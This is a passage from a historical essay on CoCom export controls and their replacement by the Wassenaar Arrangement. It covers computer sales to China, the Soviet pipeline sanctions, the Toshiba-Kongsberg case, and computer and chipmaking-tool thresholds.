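By 1972 Washington had its own commercial reason to stop restricting exports to China more tightly than exports to the Soviet Union. The State Department argued in March of that year that the stricter controls hurt American firms most, because they led in computers, communications equipment and aircraft electronics. The embargo blocked their more sophisticated products but allowed those of less advanced competitors. Nixon took this advice over the Defense Department's objections, and in March 1974 he made American restrictions on computer sales to China the same as those on sales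 to the Soviet Union.

The common controls still had some force. When Japan's prime minister, Kakuei Tanaka, was preparing to visit Beijing in September 1972, a Japanese manufacturer suggested that he take computers as gifts. His government liked the idea but could not get CoCom's approval. France, however, bypassed the committee that year and used a Swiss subsidiary to sell China a cine-theodolite, an instrument for tracking missiles.

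The most important computer sale of the decade shows how another CoCom member could wear down American resistance. In 1974 the French subsidiary of the American manufacturer Control Data agreed with a French oil-survey firm to sell China a Cyber 172 computer and software for $6.7 million. The Chinese wanted to use it to process seismic data in the search for offshore oil. The sale needed an American licence and CoCom's approval, and Control Data applied for the licence in May 1975.

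That September, Washington refused to let another American company, Burroughs, sell China a computer of similar power. The Burroughs machine had many possible uses, so American officials wanted strict on-site safeguards against military use, which China would not accept. The Cyber had a narrower purpose, and the French government was pressing for a decision.

The two sides slowly worked out a compromise. The State Department gave up some of the procedures it required of Soviet buyers and accepted a letter from the Chinese importer instead of a formal statement about the computer's use. Control Data would keep a technician on site for 18 months, though without unrestricted access to the machine. The Ford administration approved the sale in October 1976 and withdrew its objection in CoCom. The computer, far larger than any a capitalist country had sold to China before, arrived in September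 1979. The safeguards for China had become weaker than those for the Soviet Union, although no list had changed.

By the late 1970s members were also arguing over who had the right to ask for exceptions. When the United States requested one in July 1978 for an IBM computer going to China, Japan objected that most of the machine came from IBM's Japanese subsidiary, so Japan should make the request. West Germany agreed, and nobody in the dispute argued against letting China have the computer. The United States withdrew its request, Japan submitted one instead, and CoCom approved it.

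### Bryant Grinder and the American example

The political scientist Michael Mastanduno argued in *Economic Containment* (1992) that American conduct eroded discipline in CoCom. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, which he co-wrote, restates his argument that as Washington asked for more exceptions, the other members did too, and in some cases ignored the committee altogether.

In one of the American exceptions, the Nixon administration let Bryant Grinder sell the Soviet Union some of its precision machines for producing ball bearings. Very accurate bearings are important in missile guidance, and *Hard Then, Harder Now* concludes that the machines likely helped the Soviets improve theirs.

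Gustafson was more cautious in *Selling the Russians the Rope?* (1981), a study for the research organization RAND. The study cited the sale as a possible example of an import that fills one gap in an otherwise mature technology and so allows a weapon to improve rapidly. But Gustafson thought no single export was likely to give Moscow a sudden strategic advantage, because major weapons depend on many technologies and the Soviet military already had the best the country could make.

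Whether or not Bryant Grinder's machines improved Soviet missiles, their sale gave other members a precedent to cite. France later broke CoCom's rules by selling the Soviets milling machines, which encouraged Toshiba to do the same. French officials said the machines were only "slightly above" the limits, détente had been "in vogue" and CoCom "did not work very well". The last reason fits Mastanduno's argument, since the United States' many exceptions were part of how CoCom worked. But the second suggests that détente was a common cause of the American and French sales, and none of the three refers to an American sale.

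### Computers, détente and the order of moves

America's lead in computers explains the number of American exceptions more simply than weak discipline does. Computers made up 39 percent of the value of approved exceptions in 1972 and 63 percent in 1977, according to OTA, and American firms were the preferred or only suppliers of many of them. A country that leads the world in the most heavily controlled product will ask for many exceptions even if it is no more lenient than its allies. OTA suggested this as one reason for the American total.

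This explains why Washington asked so often, but the requests could still do harm. Allied officials saw the United States urge vigilance while asking for more exceptions than any other member, and OTA's interviewers heard many complaints of hypocrisy. They also heard from American executives who believed that European and Japanese firms routinely evaded the rules, often with their governments' help, though the executives had little more than anecdotes to support this. Even unfounded suspicion weakens members' confidence that others are complying, and that confidence keeps them from selling.

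Détente is a more serious alternative to Mastanduno's explanation, because it gave every member a reason to relax controls at about the same time. In early 1972 Samuels told Nixon, in *Export of Integrated Circuit Technology to Eastern Europe*, that he had to consider British and French proposals to export the technology to Poland alongside an American proposal to export it to Romania. None of these exporters had waited to see another succeed.

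*Study of the COCOM System* (Johnson 1973), the January 1973 version of the memorandum that Irwin had drafted, presents the U.S. government's view. The United States generally favored wider controls, while its partners were "constantly seeking reductions in the embargo coverage". According to the 1973 version, détente and commercial pressure, both at home and abroad, had made an old disagreement worse. In his draft, Irwin had blamed the difficulties on détente and trade alone.

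American officials disagreed about the remedy. State and Commerce wanted to cut the list to the minimum that strategic arguments could justify, which they hoped would satisfy the allies. Defense wanted to persuade the allies that export controls saved money on defense, and warned that American concessions did not appease them. Allied requests continued after the list reviews of 1972 and 1976, which largely supports that warning. But Defense's plan depended on persuading allies who mostly saw trade with the East as good business and good diplomacy.

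CoCom's consensus rule also makes the sequence of events misleading. Japan and Britain could ask for looser computer controls in 1968, but they could not change the common rules until the United States agreed. Any lawful relaxation therefore had to coincide with American consent or follow it, even if the allies had wanted it for years. This timing makes the allies appear to have copied the United States, although in the China case the United States had mostly stopped blocking changes they already wanted.

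The data on exceptions cannot settle the matter either. If Mastanduno is right, American requests rose first and allied requests followed. But OTA's breakdown by country starts only in 1971, after the value of exceptions had more than tripled between 1969 and 1970. After 1971 the American share of approvals stayed close to half, so American and allied exceptions rose roughly together. One would expect this if détente was driving both, but it is also compatible with the allies responding quickly to American requests.

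### What American conduct did change

Washington's treatment of the committee supports Mastanduno's view more strongly than the number of exceptions it requested. West German officials told OTA that American decisions were slow and unpredictable. They cited a computer that the American company Sperry Univac wanted to sell to TASS, the Soviet news agency. President Carter refused the licence in July 1978, while he was using export controls to protest against the treatment of Soviet dissidents, and reversed the policy in April 1979. By then a French firm had taken over the order, so the refusal had not kept the technology from the Soviets.

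Allies also suspected commercial motives when Washington objected to their sales. West Germany's Kraftwerk Union had agreed to build a $600 million nuclear power plant in Kaliningrad, in the Soviet Union. The United States and Britain objected in CoCom in January 1975, citing the lack of international inspections of Soviet nuclear facilities. Bonn abandoned the project in March 1976. The official reason was a dispute with Moscow over supplying electricity to West Berlin, but there was much speculation that American objections had ended the project and were meant to protect Westinghouse, an American competitor. OTA thought such suspicions might be entirely unfounded, but American behavior had made them easy to believe.

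In February 1979 the State Department went further and adopted a policy of bypassing CoCom on sensitive sales to China. Allies were to raise such sales with Washington "bilaterally at the highest political level" and to keep any special arrangement for China out of CoCom discussions. Japan had already complained that the United States and Britain put their diplomatic goals ahead of CoCom's procedures. Japan decided to "calmly accept" their preferential treatment of China and to seek "flexible measures" of its own, while still appealing for compliance with the rules. This is the clearest case in the decade of a follower changing its conduct in response to the leader. But Washington had come to regard China as a counterweight to Moscow, so the case is weaker evidence of whether Japan would have relaxed controls on the Soviet Union.

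CoCom survived the decade. OTA found officials in Bonn, Paris and Tokyo who still considered it useful, although the French complained about it most. The officials said they would restrict military technology even without CoCom, because they too felt threatened by the Soviet Union. But OTA expected European governments to loosen their controls on dual-use industrial goods if the committee disappeared. American pressure mattered most for these goods, including computers, which made up most of the exceptions.

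## Grain, the gas pipeline and the tightening of the 1980s

In the 1970s the United States obtained more CoCom exceptions than any other member. In the 1980s it tried to make the committee stricter. It largely succeeded with technology that had clear military uses. But after resuming its own grain sales to the Soviet Union, it failed to persuade its allies to give up contracts for a Soviet gas pipeline.

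### The response to Afghanistan

Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. The next month President Carter stopped the sale of about 17 million tons of grain to the Soviet Union, but still allowed the 8 million tons a year that a 1975 agreement obliged the United States to supply. Grain had never been on CoCom's lists, so the embargo depended on other exporters choosing not to fill the gap, and Argentina filled much of it. American farmers resented losing the business. Ronald Reagan promised in his 1980 campaign to end the embargo and did so in April 1981, while Soviet troops were still in Afghanistan.

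CoCom's response lasted longer. The United States persuaded the other members to allow no more exceptions for Soviet purchases of embargoed goods, according to *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System*, a chapter of a 1987 National Academies report. The policy was easy to enforce because, under the consensus rule, Washington could have blocked every exception by itself. Washington also made a visible sacrifice, since it had to stop requesting exceptions for its own firms.

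Governments could still bypass the committee, as they had in the 1970s. In late 1981 France allowed the electronics firm Thomson-CSF to sell the Soviets systems for controlling the flow of gas in the new pipeline, after removing some computer technology from the order. According to Hardt and Gold's briefing for Congress, *Soviet Gas Pipeline* (1982), France did not refer the sale to CoCom because it considered the equipment non-strategic.

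Washington also proposed embargoing "turnkey" projects worth more than $100 million, in which a Western firm delivers a complete plant. The National Academies cited this as an example of using CoCom to punish Soviet behavior, which the allies usually resisted, and warned that such proposals could endanger the embargo on truly strategic goods.

### The pipeline ban

The pipeline was to run 3,000 miles from the Urengoi field in Siberia and triple Soviet gas exports to Western Europe. European governments wanted the gas to replace some of their OPEC oil, and they wanted the equipment orders because their steel and machinery industries were in a slump. Hardt and Gold put the orders for this and other Soviet pipelines at $10 billion to $15 billion in the first half of the decade. The Reagan administration feared that Moscow would threaten to cut off the gas in a crisis and would spend the earnings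 from gas on Western technology. Mastanduno (1990), in *CoCom and American Export Control Policy*, describes American policy in these years as economic warfare, meaning the use of broad export restrictions to slow Soviet economic growth. Most allied governments did not share that aim.

Poland's communist government declared martial law on 13 December 1981. Reagan held Moscow responsible, and on 29 December he suspended licences to export oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. The pipeline needed 42 compressor stations, and their European suppliers all relied on a component that General Electric had patented. The company lost $175 million in sales of rotors and other parts.

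The allies did little to support the ban. West Germany had promised not to undermine American sanctions, but in January its economics minister, Otto Lambsdorff, told the cabinet that the promise covered only new contracts in which an American firm was the prime contractor. General Electric was a subcontractor, so the German compressor contract could go ahead. In February Japan let Komatsu complete a sale of pipelaying machines similar to those the American firm Caterpillar could no longer deliver.

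One French firm, Alsthom-Atlantique, could make the missing rotors under a General Electric licence. To prevent this, on 18 June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign firms using American technology. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), the legal basis was a clause that American firms had included in technology contracts since the early 1950s, which bound the foreign partner to follow US export rules.

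Reagan was now applying new rules to contracts that European firms had already signed. The European Community's foreign ministers called this a violation of international law, and four governments openly defied the rules. The table draws on Hardt and Gold's chronology for 1982.

| Country | Government's response | First shipment after the June ban | American penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Ordered firms in July to honor their contracts | Three compressors, August | Two firms lost access to all American goods, services and technology |
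| Italy | Declared in July that firms would honor their contracts | Two compressors, September | One firm lost access to American oil and gas equipment and technology |
| Britain | Ordered four firms in August to honor their contracts | Six turbines, September | The same limited penalty for John Brown and three subsidiaries |
| West Germany | Chancellor Schmidt said in July that it would keep to the agreements | Two turbines, October | The same limited penalty for four firms |

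Dresser France could not obey both the American and French governments. Its parent company in Dallas ordered it to stop work on the Soviet contract, and the French government then used a 1959 law to requisition its services and make it continue. Any firm that obeyed Washington now risked breaking the law at home. When Dresser France shipped the goods, Washington penalized it. Within days, four senior officials advised Reagan to soften the penalties, which is why the later ones were much milder.

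Reagan withdrew the December and June measures on 13 November 1982, saying that the allies had agreed on a common approach to trade with the East. Margaret Thatcher, who had complained of being "deeply wounded by a friend", welcomed the withdrawal and the agreement in a parliamentary answer recorded in Hansard's *Soviet Pipeline Sanctions*. France dissociated itself from the agreement. French officials said that Washington had pressed its allies for two days to endorse the announcement, according to The Press's *France remains apart from gasline accord* (1982). The officials thought Reagan wanted to make a gesture to the new leadership in Moscow after Leonid Brezhnev's death.

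The allies' pipeline sales did not breach CoCom's embargo, which did not cover pipeline equipment. After martial law in Poland, Washington had proposed adding oil and gas equipment to the list, but the allies had resisted. Although the sequence fits the theory that followers leak first, since the allies sold, Washington protested, and it then let American firms sell too, the allies were refusing to join a new American sanction, and the common controls stayed in place.

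The administration had expected the ban to delay the pipeline by up to two years. Ed Hewett, an economist at the Brookings Institution, told Congress that a significant delay was unlikely, because the Soviets could combine the available European turbines with their own. *Hard Then, Harder Now* also concludes that the embargo had almost no effect on the Soviet Union.

### Grain for Moscow

The grain trade made the American position harder to defend. In late July 1982, six weeks after extending the pipeline ban to European firms, Reagan offered to renew the grain agreement with Moscow for another year. European ministers could fairly object that a turbine factory in Glasgow would lose its Soviet customers while a farmer in Kansas kept his. According to an article in Riddle, an online journal about Russia, lifting the grain embargo removed much of the pipeline sanctions' legitimacy, and American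 reluctance to bear costs undermined their credibility. Some American companies, notably General Electric and Caterpillar, did bear costs, but Washington had exempted grain, the largest American export to the Soviet Union.

American officials replied that the two trades were fundamentally different. The Soviets consumed the grain and paid for it in hard currency, which they could then no longer spend on Western machinery. The pipeline would earn them hard currency for decades, perhaps as much as $11.1 billion a year by the mid-1980s, according to a Defense Intelligence Agency estimate that Hardt and Gold cite. European banks were also lending Moscow the money to build it. The German loan carried an effective interest rate of about 9.6 percent, below the rate at which banks lent to one another. The grain trade also made the Soviets dependent on the United States, whereas the pipeline would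 make Europe dependent on Soviet gas.

The point about hard currency was reasonable. But the Soviets bought foreign grain because they found it cheaper than producing more themselves, so the purchases also freed resources for other uses. Washington itself had argued in 1980 that withholding grain would hurt them. The distinction also spared the leader's main export, so it was bound to look self-serving.

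Grain probably did not cause the defiance, though. The allies had wanted the gas and the orders before Reagan lifted the grain embargo, and the attempt to override signed contracts would have angered them anyway. The grain sales gave them a good public argument for doing what they already wanted, and they remembered it. In interviews for the National Academies' *The United States and the Federal Republic of Germany*, from about 1990, a West German official pointed out that the United States sold the Soviets farm products rather than industrial goods, yet was still blocking looser controls on trade with the Soviets. Most interviewees nevertheless saw no sign that Washington systematically used CoCom for commercial gain.

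### Toshiba and Kongsberg

While governments were arguing about turbines, a Japanese and a Norwegian company were secretly breaking CoCom's rules. According to *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989), the Soviets had learned from the American spy John Walker that the US Navy could track their submarines by propeller noise. They looked for machines that could cut smoother, quieter propellers. In 1980 a Soviet trade organization approached a small Japanese trading firm, which put it in touch with Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Toshiba Corporation.

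King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) lists what the Soviets bought. In April 1981 they ordered four milling machines for $17.4 million. Each was two storeys high and could shape a propeller 30 feet across, moving its cutters along nine axes at once. Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker, supplied the computers to guide them. In April 1983 the Soviets ordered four five-axis machines for $10.7 million. The first four machines went to a shipyard in Leningrad. CoCom prohibited machine tools with three or more independent axes, so Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that these had only two and were going to a civilian plant.

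Toshiba Machine behaved like a supplier that needs assurance that its rivals will also refuse. It had turned down a similar Soviet request in the mid-1970s, then watched a French rival, Ratier-Forest, apparently fill the order, according to an investigation described in Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise*. When the Soviets returned in 1979 and 1980, Toshiba Machine's president told the export manager to "do what had to be done to get the business".

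Toshiba had paid for the investigation while trying to avert an American import ban, so it had a reason to spread the blame. But an American official confirmed in the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba* that French equipment "was already there". The company also had a motive for selling that was unrelated to France, since the Tokyo District Court's *The State of Japan v. Toshiba Machine Co., and others* (1988) found that it had turned to communist markets in 1975 to replace business lost after the oil shock. The defendants told the court that European countries applied CoCom's rules far more leniently than Japan did.

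There was some truth in this. Norwegian police found that 140 of Kongsberg's control devices had reached the Soviet Union between 1974 and 1984, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Foreign Sales of Technology to Soviets Told*. Most had gone first to other European companies, which attached them to their own milling machines and sold them on. This was leakage among followers, and the Toshiba executives blamed it on European conduct rather than American exceptions. The case also shows that a breach can do harm years later. The French sale, made during détente, helped to produce a Japanese one in 1981, after the United States had tightened its policy.

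How much Soviet submarines gained from the sale is uncertain. An American official said that they became quiet only after Toshiba's machines arrived. A Pentagon official quoted by Wrubel estimated that the Soviets had saved seven to ten years of propeller development and that countering the gain would cost the United States $25 billion to $30 billion. Other estimates of the damage ran from $1 billion to $100 billion, according to King's College London. But Soviet engineers were making their own advances, and no one could cleanly separate the effects of those advances from the effects of the machines. The Tokyo District Court saw no proof that the sale had harmed international peace and security.

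The story reached the press in 1987. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to the Soviet bloc for a year, which cost it an estimated $100 million or more, and the chairman and president of the parent company resigned. The criminal penalties were small. The statute of limitations had expired on the original nine-axis sale, so the court could convict the company only for parts and software it sent in 1984. The court fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen, about $15,000, and gave two managers suspended prison sentences. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager with giving false information.

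Members of Congress smashed Toshiba radios with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, and the Senate voted to ban all imports from both corporate groups for two to five years. The Reagan administration objected that if the United States punished allied firms, their governments would be less willing to cooperate. According to a government paper in the CIA's files, the reforms under way in Japan and Norway were the best protection against another such sale. American companies that depended on Toshiba's parts also lobbied against the ban. The milder 1988 trade act banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years, and barred the parent companies only from selling to the US government.

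The Christian Science Monitor reported that critics complained Washington had not singled out British, French or German firms that had also sold strategic equipment. This selective punishment may have deterred Japanese and Norwegian exporters more than French ones.

### How CoCom became stricter

At the Ottawa summit of July 1981, Reagan persuaded the allies to hold CoCom's first ministerial-level meeting in 25 years. Two more high-level meetings followed. The National Academies describe what they did:

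| Meeting | Main business |
|---|---|
| January 1982 | Began a full review of the control list and called for equally effective enforcement in every country |
| April 1983 | Took up the lack of staff, space and equipment at the Paris headquarters |
| February 1985 | Approved the results of the list review, made reviews continuous and sped up exceptions for China |

The headquarters had only about a dozen permanent staff and a budget of roughly $500,000, according to Wrubel. The members improved it and created a group of military experts to advise on which technologies mattered. Until then, smaller countries had often relied on advice from their own industries.

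The new list added semiconductor manufacturing equipment, robotics, software and certain machine tools. In return, the members settled a ten-year argument over computers by lifting controls on the less powerful ones. So the United States got stricter controls on advanced technology partly by giving up controls its allies thought pointless. It was also relaxing controls on China as it tightened those on the Soviet Union, and by the mid-1980s most American requests for exceptions were for sales to China.

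Washington also offered inducements to countries outside CoCom. Under American law, a country that adopted equivalent controls could get the same favorable licensing treatment as a member. Several European neutrals agreed to protect technology that came from CoCom countries, but most would not restrict their own products. The system remained weakest at controlling goods that passed through third countries.

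Enforcement improved most after the Toshiba scandal. According to Wrubel, Washington had often overlooked allied evasions before then because it feared breaking up CoCom. After the scandal, Japan planned to increase its export inspectors from 34 to 80 and raised the maximum prison term for violations from three years to five. Norway, which had only six licensing officials, proposed hiring more and extending the time limit for prosecution from two years to ten. The threat of losing the American market must have made Tokyo take enforcement more seriously, since Toshiba alone sold more than $2 billion of goods a year in the United States.

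The National Academies attributed the recovery mainly to agreement about the Soviet threat. The allies had argued over the scope of the controls, but none seriously disputed that Soviet purchases of advanced technology were dangerous. New documents from a source inside the KGB also showed Washington how methodically the Soviets collected Western technology. The Pentagon used them to calculate that the American lead in microelectronics had shrunk from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*.

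A shared sense of threat was not enough by itself to secure the allies' cooperation. In January 1982 West Germany joined the effort to strengthen CoCom and accepted controls on military technology, but it rejected a ban on gas equipment and exempted its pipeline contract from its promise to support American sanctions. The lifting of the grain embargo had not stopped the allies from agreeing to the ministerial meeting three months later. They seem to have judged each American request largely by whether the goods were strategic and what giving them up would cost.

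In 1987 the National Academies' panel predicted that serious differences among the allies would emerge only if they came to disagree sharply about Soviet behavior under Mikhail Gorbachev.

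## The end of CoCom and the weaker regime that replaced it

Between 1990 and 1994, CoCom's members cut their control list, offered their former targets a partnership and then closed the committee. They agreed on most of this because the Soviet threat had faded so quickly. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced CoCom in 1996, had similar control lists but gave no member a veto over another's sales.

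### The list shrinks

West Germany pushed harder than any other foreign government for looser controls. In 1989 its parliament heard proposals to abolish CoCom, according to *Controls Still Needed on High Technology Exports to the U.S.S.R* (McLaughlin, 1990), a paper for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. American companies such as IBM and AT&T also lobbied for relaxation. In June 1990 the House of Representatives voted 312 to 86 for a bill that would have emptied the American control list and put back only the items that officials could justify.

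President George H. W. Bush had already proposed on 2 May that CoCom drop or trim more than 40 of its 120 categories and then write a much shorter "core list" from scratch. The Commerce Department had pushed for the change, and the State Department and the Pentagon accepted it. CoCom's members adopted the proposal in Paris on 6–7 June. They deleted 30 items on 1 July and scheduled eight more for deletion in August. For another seven, a seller now only had to notify the other members.

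McLaughlin wanted to ease controls on the Soviet Union only as Moscow reduced its forces, which still included 30,000 nuclear warheads and 4.5 million troops. CoCom treated the Soviet Union more strictly than its former satellites. Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland could qualify for looser rules if they ended intelligence cooperation with Moscow and kept the imported goods in civilian use. East Germany had its own temporary list until unification made it part of a CoCom member.

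In May 1991 CoCom's members agreed to stop controlling exports of goods that were widely available outside CoCom. According to Johnston's *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (1998), they judged that outside suppliers could offer computers capable of up to 26 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

The Soviet Union broke up that December. In June 1992 CoCom created a Cooperation Forum, which offered the former target countries easier access to technology if they built their own export controls. Britain wanted to begin with modest procedural concessions and go further as each country enforced its controls, became more democratic and carried out arms control agreements, according to the summary of a Foreign Office file in *Page 156 from FCO 177-654* (2023). The forum first met that November, a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1993).

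### Closing the committee

CoCom was adapting to its new circumstances and might have survived, as NATO did. *The Reincarnation of CoCom* (Lipson 1999) describes two accounts of who decided to end it. American officials traced the decision to talks between Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin in April 1993. The journalist Michael Lelyveld wrote that Germany had demanded CoCom's abolition once the Soviet Union broke up. Both could be true, since Germany may have wanted to close the committee for some time before Washington stopped defending it.

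Governments ended CoCom partly because they had grown more worried about their companies' competitiveness, and many felt that the United States dominated the committee. European officials had told the National Academies that American controls on trade among the allies seemed to threaten their sovereignty. Washington had also come to believe that the embargo was hurting American interests by making it harder for Russia to build a market economy and convert arms factories to civilian work.

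On 16 November 1993 the 17 members agreed to end CoCom "no later than 31 March 1994", a minister reported in Hansard. They had hoped to have a successor ready by then but did not. On 30 March the Clinton administration lifted its restrictions on selling most commercial computers and telecommunications equipment to Russia, Eastern Europe and China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Moves to Simplify Overseas Technology Sales*. CoCom closed the next day, beginning two years that some people called "NoCom". Its members agreed to keep using its lists in their national controls, but each could now decide for itself what to license.

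### How much the fading threat explains

This episode fits the common-cause explanation better than any other in CoCom's history. German legislators, American companies, Congress and the White House all pressed for relaxation within about a year of the fall of the Berlin Wall. CoCom adopted Bush's proposal five weeks after he made it, whereas Britain had taken almost four years after the Korean armistice to abandon the extra controls on China. Each government could see for itself that the Warsaw Pact was collapsing. But as in the 1970s, the allies could not have shortened the common list before Washington agreed.

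This explanation fits China less well. China was also a CoCom target, but its government had not fallen and its military potential had not diminished. Yet when CoCom closed because the Soviet threat had ended, the other members no longer had to submit their sales to China for approval. The United States still considered some of those sales dangerous, but most of its allies did not.

The fading threat also does not explain why the members wanted a successor, which Lipson attributes to the discovery, after the 1991 Gulf War, of how far Iraq's weapons programs had advanced. But governments that agreed the spread of weapons was dangerous in general still disagreed about which buyers were dangerous.

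### From veto to national discretion

Negotiations for a successor stalled over Russia, which had contracts to sell Iran submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft. In December 1994 the United States reportedly wanted to start the new regime without Russia. European governments thought the regime would be neither effective nor legitimate without Russia, and the United States gave way in June 1995.

The Wassenaar Arrangement's first plenary meeting, in April 1996, broke down over when members should report making a sale that another member had already refused. Most delegations wanted the seller to report such an "undercut" when it issued the licence, but Russia wanted to report only after completing the sale. France and Germany also resisted naming countries such as Iran and Iraq as targets. Russia accepted the earlier deadline in July, and 33 countries founded the regime. According to the regime's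 own history, its control lists took effect that November.

| | CoCom | Wassenaar in its early years |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The Soviet bloc and China | No named country; an informal understanding about Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea |
| Who approves a sale of a listed item | All members, so one objection blocks it | The exporting government alone |
| When other members learn of it | Before the sale | Afterward, if at all |
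| How members change the lists | By unanimity | By consensus |
| Who can join | Mainly NATO allies | Any country that meets the criteria, including former targets |

Even the informal understanding about targets was weak. A Russian representative told American auditors that Moscow considered Iran a "normal country" for export control purposes, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002). Members reported approved sales of the more sensitive dual-use items only twice a year, in aggregate. For 97 percent of listed electronics items, they shared no export information. If a member approved a sale that another had refused in the past three years, it was supposed to notify that member within 60 days of the approval, by which time it might be too late to discuss the sale.

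Under CoCom, the United States could veto exports by any member, and it used the veto more than any other member did. Wassenaar had no veto, so the United States could block only American companies' sales, and a buyer they turned away could order from a supplier in another country.

In May 1998, the U.S. Commerce Department stopped the New Jersey company Emcore from selling the Hebei Semiconductor Research Institute in China a machine for making specialized chips that could be used in missiles and satellites. The German company Aixtron then sold the institute an equivalent machine. The United States could only protest to Germany, which could reply that the United States had licensed similar machines for other Chinese buyers.

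American toolmakers had the same complaint. *Wassenaar Failure*, an American Machinist column that argued the industry's case, reported that Washington denied nearly half of their licence applications for China in the middle and late 1990s, while European applications almost always succeeded. The State Department was reluctant to protest because Wassenaar's rules let each government decide for itself which exports to approve.

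The United States also lost advance warning of other members' sales, so it could no longer negotiate safeguards as it had for the Cyber computer that went to China in the 1970s. But keeping CoCom's veto would have been awkward in a group that included Russia, which could then have blocked American exports.

### Computers: a limit that kept rising

The United States loosened its controls on powerful computers both before and after CoCom closed. Only the United States and Japan made true supercomputers, and from 1984 the two governments coordinated their export safeguards. The table's limits up to 1995 come from Johnston, and the later ones come from Commerce Department notices: the Federal Register (1999), two rules in the Federal Register's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000), *High Performance Computer Export*, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer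 Update* (2003).

| Date | Limit in MTOPS | What the limit meant |
|---|---|---|
| Before autumn 1993 | 195 | Safeguards applied to exports above this level |
| Autumn 1993 | 2,000 | New definition of a supercomputer |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | The limit came down after lobbying by the US arms control agency |
| October 1995 | 7,000 civilian; 2,000 military | Licence needed above this level for "tier 3" countries, including Russia and China |
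| August 1999 | 12,300 civilian; 6,500 military | Same countries |
| March 2000 | 20,000 civilian | Same countries |
| October 2000 | 28,000 | Same countries, with no separate military limit |
| Early 2001 | 85,000 | Same countries |
| December 2003 | 190,000 | Most destinations needed no licence up to this level |

The last row shows a different kind of limit, the threshold for the control list itself. The United States raised it in 2003 to match a change that Wassenaar's members had agreed on a year earlier. Before then, the list covered computers above 28,000 MTOPS, but an exception let many of them be exported without an individual licence.

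Johnston attributes the relaxations of 1993 and 1995 mainly to industry pressure. Computer companies had lobbied hard during the 1992 election campaign, and Clinton had substantial support from California's technology firms. The companies had a case about foreign competition. In 1993 a Sun Microsystems executive complained of losing workstation and personal computer sales to Taiwanese and Korean firms outside CoCom. But foreign availability was hard to show for the most powerful machines. One business lobbyist wanted Washington to lift controls in anticipation of foreign competition, because a company would already have lost customers by the time it could prove the competition existed.

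Both sides cited India. The American company Cray applied in 1990 to sell India a supercomputer, and the deal collapsed in 1993 after India had built its own. Industry called the case a horror story. Supporters of controls replied that India had to build a machine because nobody else would sell it one, and that the delay had slowed its nuclear weapons work.

By 2000 the better argument for raising the limits was that ordinary computers had reached them. The Federal Register justified the 28,000 MTOPS limit by the "widespread commercial availability" of such machines. That is a broader test than foreign availability, since the machines might be American. GAO found that buyers could link uncontrolled computers into clusters that reached 70,000 MTOPS, and a licence limit on single machines could not prevent this. Industry pressure therefore probably explains the large early relaxations better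 than foreign availability does, while technical progress made the later ones hard to avoid.

A scandal slowed the relaxation of export controls for a while. The 1995 rules let exporters judge whether a buyer was civilian. In February 1997 Russia's atomic energy minister announced that a nuclear weapons laboratory had acquired several computers from Silicon Graphics, a Californian company. They ran at about 4,500 MTOPS, more than twice the limit for military buyers. The company said Russian officials had told it the computers were for environmental science. In April an American official told Congress that 47 American-made supercomputers were in use in China.

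Congress tightened the rules that November. Exporters had to give advance notice of sales above a set level, and the president could raise that level for tier 3 countries only 180 days after reporting to Congress. The licence limits did not rise again until August 1999, but the civilian limit for tier 3 countries then went from 7,000 to 85,000 MTOPS in less than two years. By early 2001 the waiting period had fallen to 60 days.

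Other members wanted looser controls even without this example. In 2001 most of Wassenaar's members wanted to remove all controls on general-purpose microprocessors and drastically relax the limits on computers, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 107-235*, a presidential report. The members did not reach consensus, so the common list stayed stricter than many of them wanted.

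### Chipmaking tools for China

For chipmaking tools, the common list had little effect on what members sold. GAO concluded in 2002 that the United States was the only Wassenaar member concerned about China's purchases of these tools. The list's threshold was a feature size (roughly the width of a chip's smallest parts) of 0.5 microns, but European, Japanese and American authorities were all licensing tools at least two generations more advanced.

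In 1986 China's chipmakers were seven to ten years behind American ones. By 2002 the gap was two years or less, according to GAO. China's best factories could make chips with 0.18-micron features, compared with 0.13 microns in the United States. Foreign companies had supplied much of the money and know-how through joint ventures and their own factories.

American officials told GAO that they tried to keep China at least two generations behind, but no regulation set this goal, and the departments later denied that it was policy. Between fiscal years 1997 and 2000, they reviewed applications to export nearly $1.6 billion worth of chipmaking equipment and materials to China, but denied only about half of one percent by value. They approved many sales on condition that the buyer use the equipment only in certain ways, but American officials in China had not checked any of this equipment in the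 previous five years.

A company could lose a sale to licensing delays even when Washington did not refuse it. In 2001 the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, tired of waiting for an American licence, cancelled an order with the Californian company ETEC and bought a machine from the Swedish company Micronic instead. The Commerce Department later allowed ETEC to sell SMIC a more advanced model. This sequence fits the theory that followers leak first, since a foreign competitor supplied the buyer before the leading member relaxed. But all the main suppliers were already licensing advanced tools, and GAO's evidence does not show which of them started first.

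The State Department objected that GAO had ignored what China might have bought without controls, and thought China would have obtained better equipment sooner. This is plausible, since licence conditions and delays must have deterred some sales. GAO declined to speculate, and the Commerce Department could not settle the question because it had not completed a foreign availability study for these tools since 1987.

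The United States then relaxed its controls for selected buyers. In June 2007 the Commerce Department introduced a "validated end-user" program that let approved Chinese companies receive certain controlled goods without a separate licence for each shipment. GAO's *Export Controls* (2008) warned that the department had no procedures for visiting these companies to check how they used the goods.

### Russia inside the regime

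Wassenaar grew to 42 members, and its lists remained useful for years. Members added rules, including controls on encryption, as well as deleting them. Many countries outside the group copied the lists, and the European Union based its own dual-use controls on them.

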